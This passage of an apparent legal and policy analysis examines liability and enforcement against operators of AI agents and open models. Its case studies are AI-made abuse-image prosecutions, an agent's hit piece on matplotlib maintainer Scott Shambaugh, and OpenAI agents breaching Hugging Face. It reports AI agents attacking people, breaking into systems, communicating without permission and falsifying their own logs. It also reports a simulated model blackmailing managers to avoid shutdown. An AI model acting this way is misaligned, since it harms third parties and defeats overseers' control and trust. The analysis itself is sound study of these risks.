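Market surveillance authorities usually inspect things that companies sell, so they would have the same difficulty with the agent in Lyon as Ng's regulator of applications would. No one has to enter the agent in the Union's database unless it is high-risk. The authority would have to wait for a complaint, which would contain the same email address the police already had. The Act covers deployers outside the Union if their system's output is used inside it, so the operator would still be subject to the rules after moving to Ohio, but enforcing them would be much harder.

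### Who could be sued

The Act provides for fines but gives victims no claim for damages. They must claim under national law or the Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm done by defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly covers software. The 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was a product, and probably still governs models published earlier, including K3.

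The victims in the running example would get no compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, such as money paid on a false invoice.

Suppose instead that the agent sells people a program that destroys their family photographs. The directive covers this kind of harm, but it excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and that exclusion matters here. If the agent runs on an altered open model, the victims could consider claims against several people.

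| Possible defendant | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Company that published the original weights as part of its business | Open to a claim, but can answer that the defect came from the later alteration |
| Volunteer who removed the refusals and republished the model | Excluded, if this was no part of any business |
| Company that sells a ready-made agent built on the altered model | Liable, even for a defect in the free model inside it |
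| Operator who assembled the agent to make money | Possibly liable as the manufacturer, since the directive covers products that people make for their own use |

The directive favors victims when a company is responsible for the product. It imposes the joint and several liability that a16z opposed, and a company can't reduce its share because a third party's misuse contributed to the harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* accordingly lists product liability for deployers of altered models among the safeguards against the removal of refusals. This safeguard is appropriate for a business that sells such a model, but it is unlikely to work against an anonymous operator with few assets.

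They could also sue the operator for negligence under national law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. That presumption would have applied to private users only if they had interfered with the system's operation or had failed to set its conditions of operation when they should have. The directive would not have imposed strict liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

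Victims of large companies lost something by this, since the evidence they need is often in the company's files. It made very little difference to victims of the agent in Lyon. The agent is probably not high-risk, so the power to order disclosure would not have applied, and a presumption about causation helps only victims who can name a defendant.

### Whether the Act suits agents

The European Commission holds that the Act needs no separate category for agents, because its definitions of systems and models already cover them. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents count as AI systems, but think the rules fit them badly. They argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters service, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that regulators can divide responsibility among people with distinct roles.

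The first example Gardhouse and colleagues give is an agent with a financial goal. In 2025 Anthropic told its model Claude to run a small vending business in its office and make a profit. Claude found suppliers and responded to what employees wanted, but it lost money, selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A later version did better at Anthropic, then lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and consistent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy requires a standard of correctness, which many of an agent's tasks lack. For example, there is no correct price for a metal cube, and an agent that scores well on an arithmetic test could still bankrupt the shop.

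They also describe a simulation in which Claude had a broad goal and access to a fictional company's emails. When it learned that managers planned to shut it down, it blackmailed them without being asked to, threatening to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds. The simulation doesn't show how often agents behave this way, but it suggests that classifying systems by their intended uses, as the Act does, can miss what an agent does to achieve its goal.

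Gardhouse and colleagues concentrate on high-risk agents that run on models with systemic risk, where the Act's duties are heaviest. An agent running on a small open model in somebody's home may fall into neither category, so their criticism, if right, applies to it more strongly. They find that the Act itself contains relatively little on deliberate misuse, while the code of practice requires the developers of the largest models to take extensive precautions against it. The Union's strongest protection against misuse therefore comes from a chapter that was added after the original proposal.

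That chapter also took effect earlier than the high-risk rules, which contain most of the Act's regulation of use. Its duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI-made abuse imagery but postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start in August 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities, which would also be responsible for the agent in Lyon.

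## Prosecutions for child abuse images made with locally run models

In 2024, Bengio cited an open model that people were using to make child abuse images as an example of a release that nobody could reverse. Police and prosecutors have dealt with such cases for several years, longer than with any other crime involving open models on private machines. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, has been available to download and run at home since 2022. Prosecutors in the United States could bring their first case without a new AI law because Congress had banned obscene computer-made images of children in 2003.

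### How the police found Steven Anderegg

In May 2024 the US government charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, with producing, distributing and possessing AI-made abuse images and with transferring such material to a minor under sixteen. GZERO Media (2024) described this as the first federal case over images made entirely by AI, and said he faced up to 70 years in prison if convicted on all four counts. According to Engadget's *The DOJ makes its first known arrest for AI-generated CSAM*, he used a fork of Stable Diffusion, meaning a version that somebody has altered and published separately. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

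In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) sets out the government's account of how Anderegg was identified. In October 2023 Meta, which owns Instagram, sent a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American tip line for child abuse images. An Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-made abuse images to a minor's account, and had said in the same conversation that he made them with Stable Diffusion. Police linked the account to Anderegg, obtained a warrant and searched his home, laptop and phones. The appeal judges took these allegations as true only to decide a point of law.

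The police found the defendant because Meta noticed a message he had sent through its service, not because of anything about the model. Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, could not see what he did on his laptop, and investigators learned which model he had used because he had told the recipient. If he had kept the images to himself, Meta would have had no message to notice. If he had sent them through an encrypted service whose owner can't read messages, the police would probably have depended on the recipient to complain.

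American law supports this kind of detection. A platform that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to NCMEC, but it need not search for it. Many platforms search anyway, and defendants have argued that this makes the platforms agents of the state, whose searches the Constitution limits. Adam Blocker argued this in a case that did not involve AI, after Dropbox reported files in his account. The court that later ruled on Anderegg was sceptical, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026), and compared Dropbox to a courier who tells the police that a parcel contains drugs. It ruled against Blocker on the narrower ground that he had consented by accepting Dropbox's terms of service, whereas someone who runs a model on a laptop has not agreed to let anyone inspect the results.

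### The ruling on private possession

The trial judge dismissed the possession charge at Anderegg's request. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal, relying on four Supreme Court decisions.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for keeping obscene films at home, even though it may ban their sale. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) allowed states to ban sexual images of real children whether or not the images are obscene, because making them involves abusing a child and circulating them adds to the injury. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possessing such images at home. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show children, since the reasons given in *Ferber*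 and *Osborne* concerned real victims. Congress responded with the 2003 law that prosecutors used against Anderegg, which covers only obscene images but does not require that the child depicted exist.

The government conceded that no image in the charges showed a real child. Anderegg could therefore argue that *Osborne* did not apply and that *Stanley* protected his possession of obscene material at home.

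The government replied that *Stanley* did not cover conduct involving interstate commerce, and it planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges rejected this argument because the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept at home. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only material showing adults, but the judges held that the decision was based on the privacy of the home.

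The government then gave four reasons for treating artificial images like real ones:

- offenders use them to groom children
- they may make abuse seem normal
- banning them would shrink the market for images of real children
- they make it harder to prove that a real child appears in any given image.

The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. The full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), notes that the Court had left room for the government to show a much stronger link between such images and abuse, but that the government only repeated its old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

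The judges were uneasy about the result, and two of the three added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance, because artificial images are now almost indistinguishable from photographs. The similarity also makes laws protecting real children harder to enforce. Investigators may spend time searching for a child who does not exist, and an offender may disguise a photograph of a real child as computer-made.

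The separate opinion also raises a point that the government had not argued. Researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image models. If developers train models on images of real abuse, demand for artificial images may be more closely tied to real victims than the Supreme Court assumed in 2002. The judges had too little evidence to go further. Stronger evidence could help the government in a later case, but it would concern the developer's choice of training data, and the remedy for that is presumably a duty on developers.

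The ruling binds courts in three states and covers only obscene images that show no real child and that the defendant keeps at home. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remain, so the government may still be able to punish someone for making an image at home even though it can't punish them for keeping it there. Other courts also allow charges for receiving such images. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene drawings of children.

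*7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court. The government ordinarily has 90 days to ask the Court to hear a case, so its deadline was November 23 unless it sought a rehearing or more time. News outlets do not appear to have reported a request by early December.

In practice, this shifts use-based law towards punishing acts that police can detect. A person who makes images and tells nobody is hard to catch in any case. If police find a collection on a laptop while investigating something else, prosecutors in those three states can no longer rely on possession alone. They must prove that the owner made, received or shared the images, or that a real child appears in them.

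### Operation Cumberland

Anderegg wrote to one recipient, whereas Operation Cumberland, a Danish investigation, led police from a supplier to his customers. Police arrested the main suspect, a Danish citizen, in November 2024. He allegedly ran an online platform for abuse images that he had made with AI. According to heise online's *Europol strikes major blow against creators of AI-generated child porn*, users around the world made a symbolic payment and received a password.

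Police in 19 countries then acted together, with support from Europol, the European Union's police agency, and made most of the arrests on February 26, 2025. By the end of that week they had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 and searched 33 homes, according to Albanian Daily News' *25 Arrested in Global Hit Against AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025).

During the investigation, Danish police told Australian police about two alleged subscribers to the platform. *Operation Cumberland* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that Australian police searched the men's homes, allegedly found abuse material on their devices and charged both with possessing it. Police in Banja Luka, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, arrested another man after receiving information from Europol, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*. It is less clear how the police first found the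 platform or matched each subscription to a person. But a password and even a small payment probably leave records, and someone who made images at home without ever subscribing would not appear in them.

Only 9% of the identified suspects had been arrested at that point, though this was an early count and Europol expected more arrests. Police may also have had no law under which to charge some of the suspects. Europol said that the lack of national legislation made the case "exceptionally challenging", according to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*. Riehle (2025), in *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, also considers the crime hard to pursue because national laws against it are missing. Existing law is sufficient only where it covers the act, and several countries had written theirs on the assumption that every such image shows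 a real child.

### What the counts can show

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child abuse images online and has them removed. In the first half of 2026, the latest period for which it has figures, it identified 6,310 AI-made images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The 40% increase is from a full year to a half year, so the monthly average nearly tripled.

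Videos increased earlier and much faster, from 13 in 2024 to more than 3,400 in 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026). Yet the combined total of images and videos rose by only 14% in 2025, to 8,029, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). If the categories match, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third that year before rising again in 2026. The count probably depends a good deal on where the analysts look and on a few people who post large collections, since it seems unlikely that a third of offenders stopped and then came back.

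AI-made material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation handles. The charity's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) records 491 reports containing such material in 2025, up from 193 the year before. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so roughly one in 600 involved AI. There are far fewer reports than images because a single report can lead to a page with many images.

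Most offenders may well escape, but comparing Cumberland's 25 arrests or 273 suspects with these thousands of images can't establish that, because the police count people and the charity counts images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says that its figures don't necessarily represent unique individuals and that some creators make large sets showing the same child. At hypothetical rates of 20 or 500 images per poster, the 6,310 images would come from about 315 or 13 people, respectively. GZERO Media reports that the government attributed 13,000 AI-made images to Anderegg alone, although the court's opinion describes only hundreds of them as sexual images of children.

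The two figures also cover different periods and places. Cumberland concerned one platform, mostly before March 2025, while the IWF counts what it finds anywhere on the open internet. Neither figure includes people who keep everything on their own machines, because they leave nothing online for the IWF to count or the police to trace. Private production could therefore double without changing either figure.

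The comparison does show that the work is growing faster than one large operation can offset. In LBC's *25 arrested as part of global crackdown*, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, is quoted as saying that people without much technical knowledge can make these images and that the growing volume makes it harder to identify offenders or victims. Nobody knows how likely offenders are to be caught, and deterrence depends almost entirely on that likelihood because they can already face decades in prison.

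### Rules on tools, platforms and systems

Lawmakers in Britain, the United States and the European Union have added rules that don't depend only on catching the person who made an image.

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, as put to Parliament in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or file made or adapted for creating child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Police can act before anyone has made an image, and prosecutors don't have to show whether a real child appears in one. The offence also covers people who alter an open model for this purpose and republish it, who often fall outside the European rules on models. A general image model doesn't count as such a tool merely because some people misuse it, so its original developer can still publish it.

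The offence is easiest to enforce against people who advertise or share such models, because their customers have to be able to find them. An adapted model on a home computer is no easier to find than the images made with it. But if police seize the computer for another reason, they can charge the owner over the model even if the images are gone.

The American Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires sites that host user posts to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to prepare for these duties, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. A separate part of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such an image.

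Removal helps a victim even when nobody knows who posted the image, and few other laws in this area provide such help. But somebody has to request it, and the Act protects only identifiable people. It would greatly help a schoolgirl whose classmate has published a fake picture of her. It would not have applied to the images in Anderegg's charges, which showed no actual child, and it does not cover copies on private machines.

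The European ban, part of the Digital Omnibus, applies from December 2, 2026, and adds AI-made child abuse images and intimate images made without consent to the practices prohibited by the AI Act. Those prohibitions generally cover putting an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so the ban regulates systems as well as their use. It is most useful against companies that offer image services in the Union, because regulators can identify them and base fines on their turnover. A private person might invoke the Act's exclusion for personal activity, in which case the police would need national criminal law. In *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation therefore asks the Union to criminalise such material in every form.

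| Rule | Type | Easiest to enforce against | Hardest to enforce against |
|---|---|---|---|
| American charges for making or sharing images | Use | Someone who sends images through a monitored service | Someone who shares nothing |
| British offence | Tool | Someone who publishes or sells an adapted model | Someone who keeps one at home |
| Take It Down Act | Platform, with an offence of publishing | A public site that has received a request | A private copy, or an image of no real person |
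| European ban | System and use | A company supplying an image generator | An anonymous individual |

None of these rules requires a general image model to pass a test before its developer publishes the weights. The public might accept such a requirement. In a poll published with the IWF's March report, 82% of British adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. But a developer who tests whether a model can produce illegal images may commit a crime if it does produce them. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and charities carry out such tests. The tests could show a developer what its model can do before release, although later retraining may change what it can do.

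### How far the comparison with agents goes

The operator of a money-making agent, like the defendant in Wisconsin, can run an altered model at home unobserved. Police are likely to find either of them only when a person or company notices something sent from the machine.

The agent's operator is in one respect easier to trace than a person who makes images, who can do so for years without contacting anybody. An agent that earns money has to write to customers and receive payments, and every email service, marketplace and bank it uses may hold a record of the operator. *Stanley* also would not protect someone whose program sends invoices to strangers, because that decision concerns what people read and watch in private.

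But those companies have to recognise that something is wrong, which is much harder with an agent. A trained reviewer can usually recognise an abuse image by looking at it, but a false invoice can be identical to a true one, and only someone who knows whether the customer owes the money can tell them apart. American platforms send apparent abuse material to a single tip line. Banks have to report suspicious transactions, but a few payments of ordinary size into a new account may not look suspicious, and email companies have no duty to report a doubtful invoice.

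Intent is also much easier to prove in the image cases. Someone who makes or buys such images has asked for something illegal, and the subscription or the requests are evidence of that intent. A search of the agent operator's laptop might turn up only a lawful instruction to earn money.

A British-style tool offence would not solve this. Parliament can ban models adapted for making abuse images because they have no legitimate use. The model behind the agent is also used to write sales letters and keep accounts, and even a copy stripped of its refusals has legitimate users, including security researchers. An offence of possessing a model "adapted for fraud" would not cover an operator who never adapted it for that purpose, and a broader offence would criminalise people who have done nothing wrong.

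Police also give abuse images higher priority than most frauds. Nineteen countries cooperated on a case involving one Danish platform, and charities employ analysts to search for the material. Victims who each lost $3 to a fake shop are unlikely to get similar attention, so police may be less likely to catch the agent's operator, even though the agent leaves more records.

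## Tracing the operator in two agent incidents of 2026

Records help investigators only if one of them leads to a person, and that happened in only one of two incidents in 2026. In February an agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and the person running it has come forward only anonymously. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were until OpenAI identified them from its own records.

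### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. In February, an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offered a small change to make the library faster. Longterm Wiki (2026) dates the account to January 31 and the incident to February 10–12. Shambaugh rejected the change. In his first post about the incident, quoted in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, he explains that matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code to take part in submitting it. Willison (2026) recounts that the account replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh.

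The blog post of about 1,100 words accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh adds the more ordinary reason that he had set the task aside for beginners to learn from, and had spent longer writing it up than doing it himself would have taken.

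About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its post rather than his. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, because readers knew which publication to blame and its reputation was at stake. Nobody could put the same pressure on the operator of the agent, MJ Rathbun.

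### What the operator had set up

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to a user's email, calendar and messaging accounts and lets it run commands on the user's computer. OpenClaw became popular among developers in late January under another name, and by March more than 260,000 users had starred it on GitHub, according to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*.

The operator came forward in mid-February with an unsigned statement, which Shambaugh published in part. It describes the agent as a social experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. After that the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its code, the usual reply was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator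 denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. (One line of the statement says "I did tell it what to say", which is probably a slip for "did not", but a court would want to ask.)

The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and to support free speech. The only rule described as real in the file was not to be obnoxious or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The agent could rewrite the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added.

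None of these instructions gave the agent an endpoint. The *About MJ Rathbun* page on its website, which named no human, also listed an aim of earning cryptocurrency to pay for further development and more access to AI models. An agent that spends its earnings on more capacity to earn is close to the maximizing agent in the running example.

The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, but did not name the models. Some may have had open weights. The mention of providers makes it likely that at least some were closed, in which case each of those companies had a customer account and saw some of the requests. Splitting requests among companies weakens one advantage of closed models described earlier, because a company looking for abuse might have seen only a few harmless questions about Python.

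Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The account was active day and night for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch, too soon after the refusal for a person to have researched and written it by hand. The operator's own writing was also quite different, with spelling mistakes that the agent's posts lacked. None of this rules out a short instruction from the operator, and only the operator has the messages that would show whether there was one.

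### What a lawsuit would need

Shambaugh wrote that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind the agent. That was true for him as a private person, but a court could probably have found out more. GitHub presumably had an email address and connection records for the account, and any company that sold the operator access to a model probably had payment details. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order such companies to hand over their records. Courts usually want evidence of a genuine claim first, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech.

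Shambaugh does not mention a lawsuit in his posts, though several claims were conceivable under American law. He found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. Someone less forgiving might still hesitate to pay a lawyer to identify a defendant who may own very little.

| Claim | What it needs | Main difficulty here |
|---|---|---|
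| Defamation | A false statement of fact about the victim, made to others with at least carelessness, that harms the victim's reputation | Much of the post was opinion, and the operator denies having read it |
| False light | Wide publicity for a false and highly offensive picture of someone, with knowledge or reckless disregard of its falsity | The operator's knowledge, and some states do not recognise the claim |
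| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct, meant or reckless, that causes severe distress | One angry post is seldom outrageous enough |
| Negligence | Careless supervision that causes harm | Courts seldom award damages on this basis for reputation alone |
| Federal cyberstalking (a crime) | A course of conduct intended to harass, intimidate or injure | No proof that the operator intended any of it |

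Defamation is the legal claim that best fits Shambaugh's case. The word "gatekeeping" would not support a claim because it is an opinion, but Shambaugh says the post also contained obvious factual errors. If one of them damaged his reputation, he would still have to show that the operator was at fault. That would be easy to show if the operator had ordered the post knowing it was false. If the agent acted alone, a jury might well find that it was careless to give the agent a public blog, tell it not to back down and let it publish posts without reviewing them.

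The operator's later conduct is harder to defend. After learning that people had objected to the post, the operator told the agent only that "you should act more professional", then left it running for six days. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online. American courts have long held that someone who knowingly leaves a defamatory notice on their own wall can be responsible for it. It is less certain that they would apply this rule to a website run by an agent, but the operator could no longer claim ignorance of the post. In some states, the time limit for a defamation claim is as short as one year and would expire in February 2027.

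Shambaugh had to protect his own reputation. He spent hours on the day of the attack writing a public reply, which he thinks worked. He asked the operator to switch the agent off, and its GitHub account went inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account's history as evidence. He wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready", but he already knew how such agents worked and had the time to respond.

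### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

Hugging Face was better placed than Shambaugh to identify its attacker because it had a security team and detailed logs, but at first it could not do so either. Investigators later reconstructed activity from July 9 to July 13, 2026, including the weekend break-in at Hugging Face. The company detected the intrusion, reported it to the police and disclosed it on July 16. By then it had logged more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Yet Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was closed or open-weight.

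OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had breached Hugging Face, either. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI's staff traced a separate security problem to the agents it had been testing and found credentials for Hugging Face's systems. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that the two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

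Hugging Face's logs showed what the attacker had done, but it took OpenAI's logs to identify the attacker. For four days after the disclosure, Hugging Face was in the same position as the victim of an anonymous operator. Police might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI on their own, but they didn't have to, because OpenAI kept records, checked them and admitted its role.

The records also let others check OpenAI's account. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from a workspace where the agents had run code, and matched them with the company's own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of their reconstruction. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical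 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR and Redwood could examine only part of the incident. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which had asked them to look only at July 7–13, although the agents had been communicating without permission since May. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the researchers found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions. METR described the falsification as small in scale, but it means that investigators cannot fully trust even a well-kept log.

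The official inquiries were possible because OpenAI had been identified. On September 9 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded documents by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He called it "reckless" for the company to continue testing after it had detected rogue behaviour. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess its models. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley complained that the report left out important details. An operator that admits responsibility can still control much of the evidence, and METR's review did not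 establish when OpenAI first knew what its agents were doing.

An agent's access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to discover. It happened in June 2026, nobody noticed it until August, and the Australian government was notified in September. Even a known operator with good records therefore doesn't guarantee a prompt warning, because someone still has to read the records and tell the victim.

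### Whether the operator of such agents commits a crime

Identifying OpenAI as the operator did not settle whether anyone had broken the law. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that a company might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on hacking, if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. The firm cites a provision of the Act that covers recklessly caused damage, and says victims might also sue for damages under the Act.

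Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, thinks a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed. The company or person would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is stricter than the usual test for recklessness, which is knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. But Ballard Spahr's theory also has a problem, because the provision requires intentional access and allows recklessness only for the damage. An operator can say they never meant the agent to enter anyone else's computer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

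Both arguments apply equally to someone running a model at home. A person who downloads a model with its refusals removed and connects it to the internet has done roughly what Ballard Spahr describes. That person might be as liable as a company, but would be much less likely to be held liable.

### The same acts from a private machine

If the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July had been run by a private operator on a downloaded open-weight model, Hugging Face would still have noticed, because its own monitoring raised the alarm. But much of the evidence that identified the attacker would have been missing.

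| What investigators had in July | Who held it | With a private operator and an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from the victim's machines | Hugging Face | Still available |
| Logs from a workspace where the agents ran code | Hugging Face's investigators | Available only if the agent used a workspace they could reach |
| Transcripts of the agents' work | OpenAI | On the operator's computer, if the operator kept them |
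| Staff who found the victim's credentials and reported them | OpenAI | Nobody, unless the operator looked and confessed |
| An organisation that senators could question | OpenAI | Nobody, until police found a name |

Police could start with the internet address an attack came from, which may lead to a home or a rented server unless the operator has disguised it. But the July agents reached Hugging Face through other parties' systems. To follow a similar trail, police would have to get records from each of those parties, some perhaps abroad, before the records expired.

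A private operator would also struggle to repeat the July attack at the same scale. About 700 agents took part, and according to Hawley's letter, an unreleased internal OpenAI model accounted for 95% of their attack activity. Kimi K3 seldom completed the simulated break-in in the government's tests. A home computer could not run hundreds of copies of it, and renting enough machines would leave a customer record. Larger attacks are therefore harder to carry out unseen, at least until smaller models improve.

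The blog post in the Rathbun case required so little computing power that an agent running on an open model could have written it on an ordinary laptop. No model provider would then have the operator's payment details, and the GitHub account would be the best lead. If the operator had opened that account with a throwaway email address and a disguised connection, even a court order might not identify them.

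### The open model that helped the defence

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the July 11 weekend hack* identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own machines. Hugging Face says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that using GLM-5.2 kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

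Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in this lesson, but it states the lesson modestly. It says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Providers of closed models could solve part of the problem by verifying security teams' identities and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would not keep the data in-house or help when the service is unavailable. Tom's Hardware notes that American export controls had kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June.

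A rule against releasing any capable model would therefore have slowed this investigation, though a narrower rule might not have. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models in the government's hacking tests but was still good enough to read the logs. Analysing an attack seems to need less skill than carrying one out, so a rule that blocked only the most dangerous models could leave defenders with useful ones. But security teams that have to find flaws before attackers do would lose more under such a rule.

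### How often police catch computer criminals

In the running example, the authorities catch 2% of operators, which may be too high. The best-known American estimate, from *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) by the think tank Third Way, is about three arrests for every 1,000 reported computer crimes, or 0.3%. Allowing for unreported crimes, Third Way thought the true figure might be nearer 0.05%.

These figures are old and difficult to update. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, but its annual count does not track whether each complaint led to an arrest or conviction. Third Way's estimate is of arrests, not all of which lead to convictions. It predates agents, and it covers foreign gangs as well as domestic offenders, who are probably easier to catch.

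With a gain of $10,000 and assets of $50,000, as before, deterrence works out as follows.

| Chance of capture | Expected penalty, if the court takes everything | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (invented earlier) | $1,000 | More than $500,000 |
| 0.3% (reported crimes) | $150 | More than $3.3 million |
| 0.05% (all crimes) | $25 | More than $20 million |

The police would have to become nearly 70 times as effective to raise the chance of capture from 0.3% to the 20% that deters this operator. If the chance stayed at 0.3%, a prison sentence would deter the operator only if it seemed as bad as losing $3.3 million.

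The table probably makes the operator's position look safer than it is, because Third Way's rate is per crime and an agent may commit many. If an operator's agent produced 100 reported frauds, each with an independent 0.3% chance of leading to arrest, the chance of at least one arrest would be

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

That would be just enough, since 26% of $50,000 is $13,000, which exceeds the gain. But the chances are not independent. If all 100 victims report the same false name and untraceable address, the hundredth complaint adds little to the first. The operator's real chance of arrest is between 0.3% and 26%, and depends mainly on whether the agent makes a mistake that exposes its operator and whether anyone connects the complaints. A maximizing agent that never stops gives investigators more opportunities than one that commits a single fraud and shuts down.

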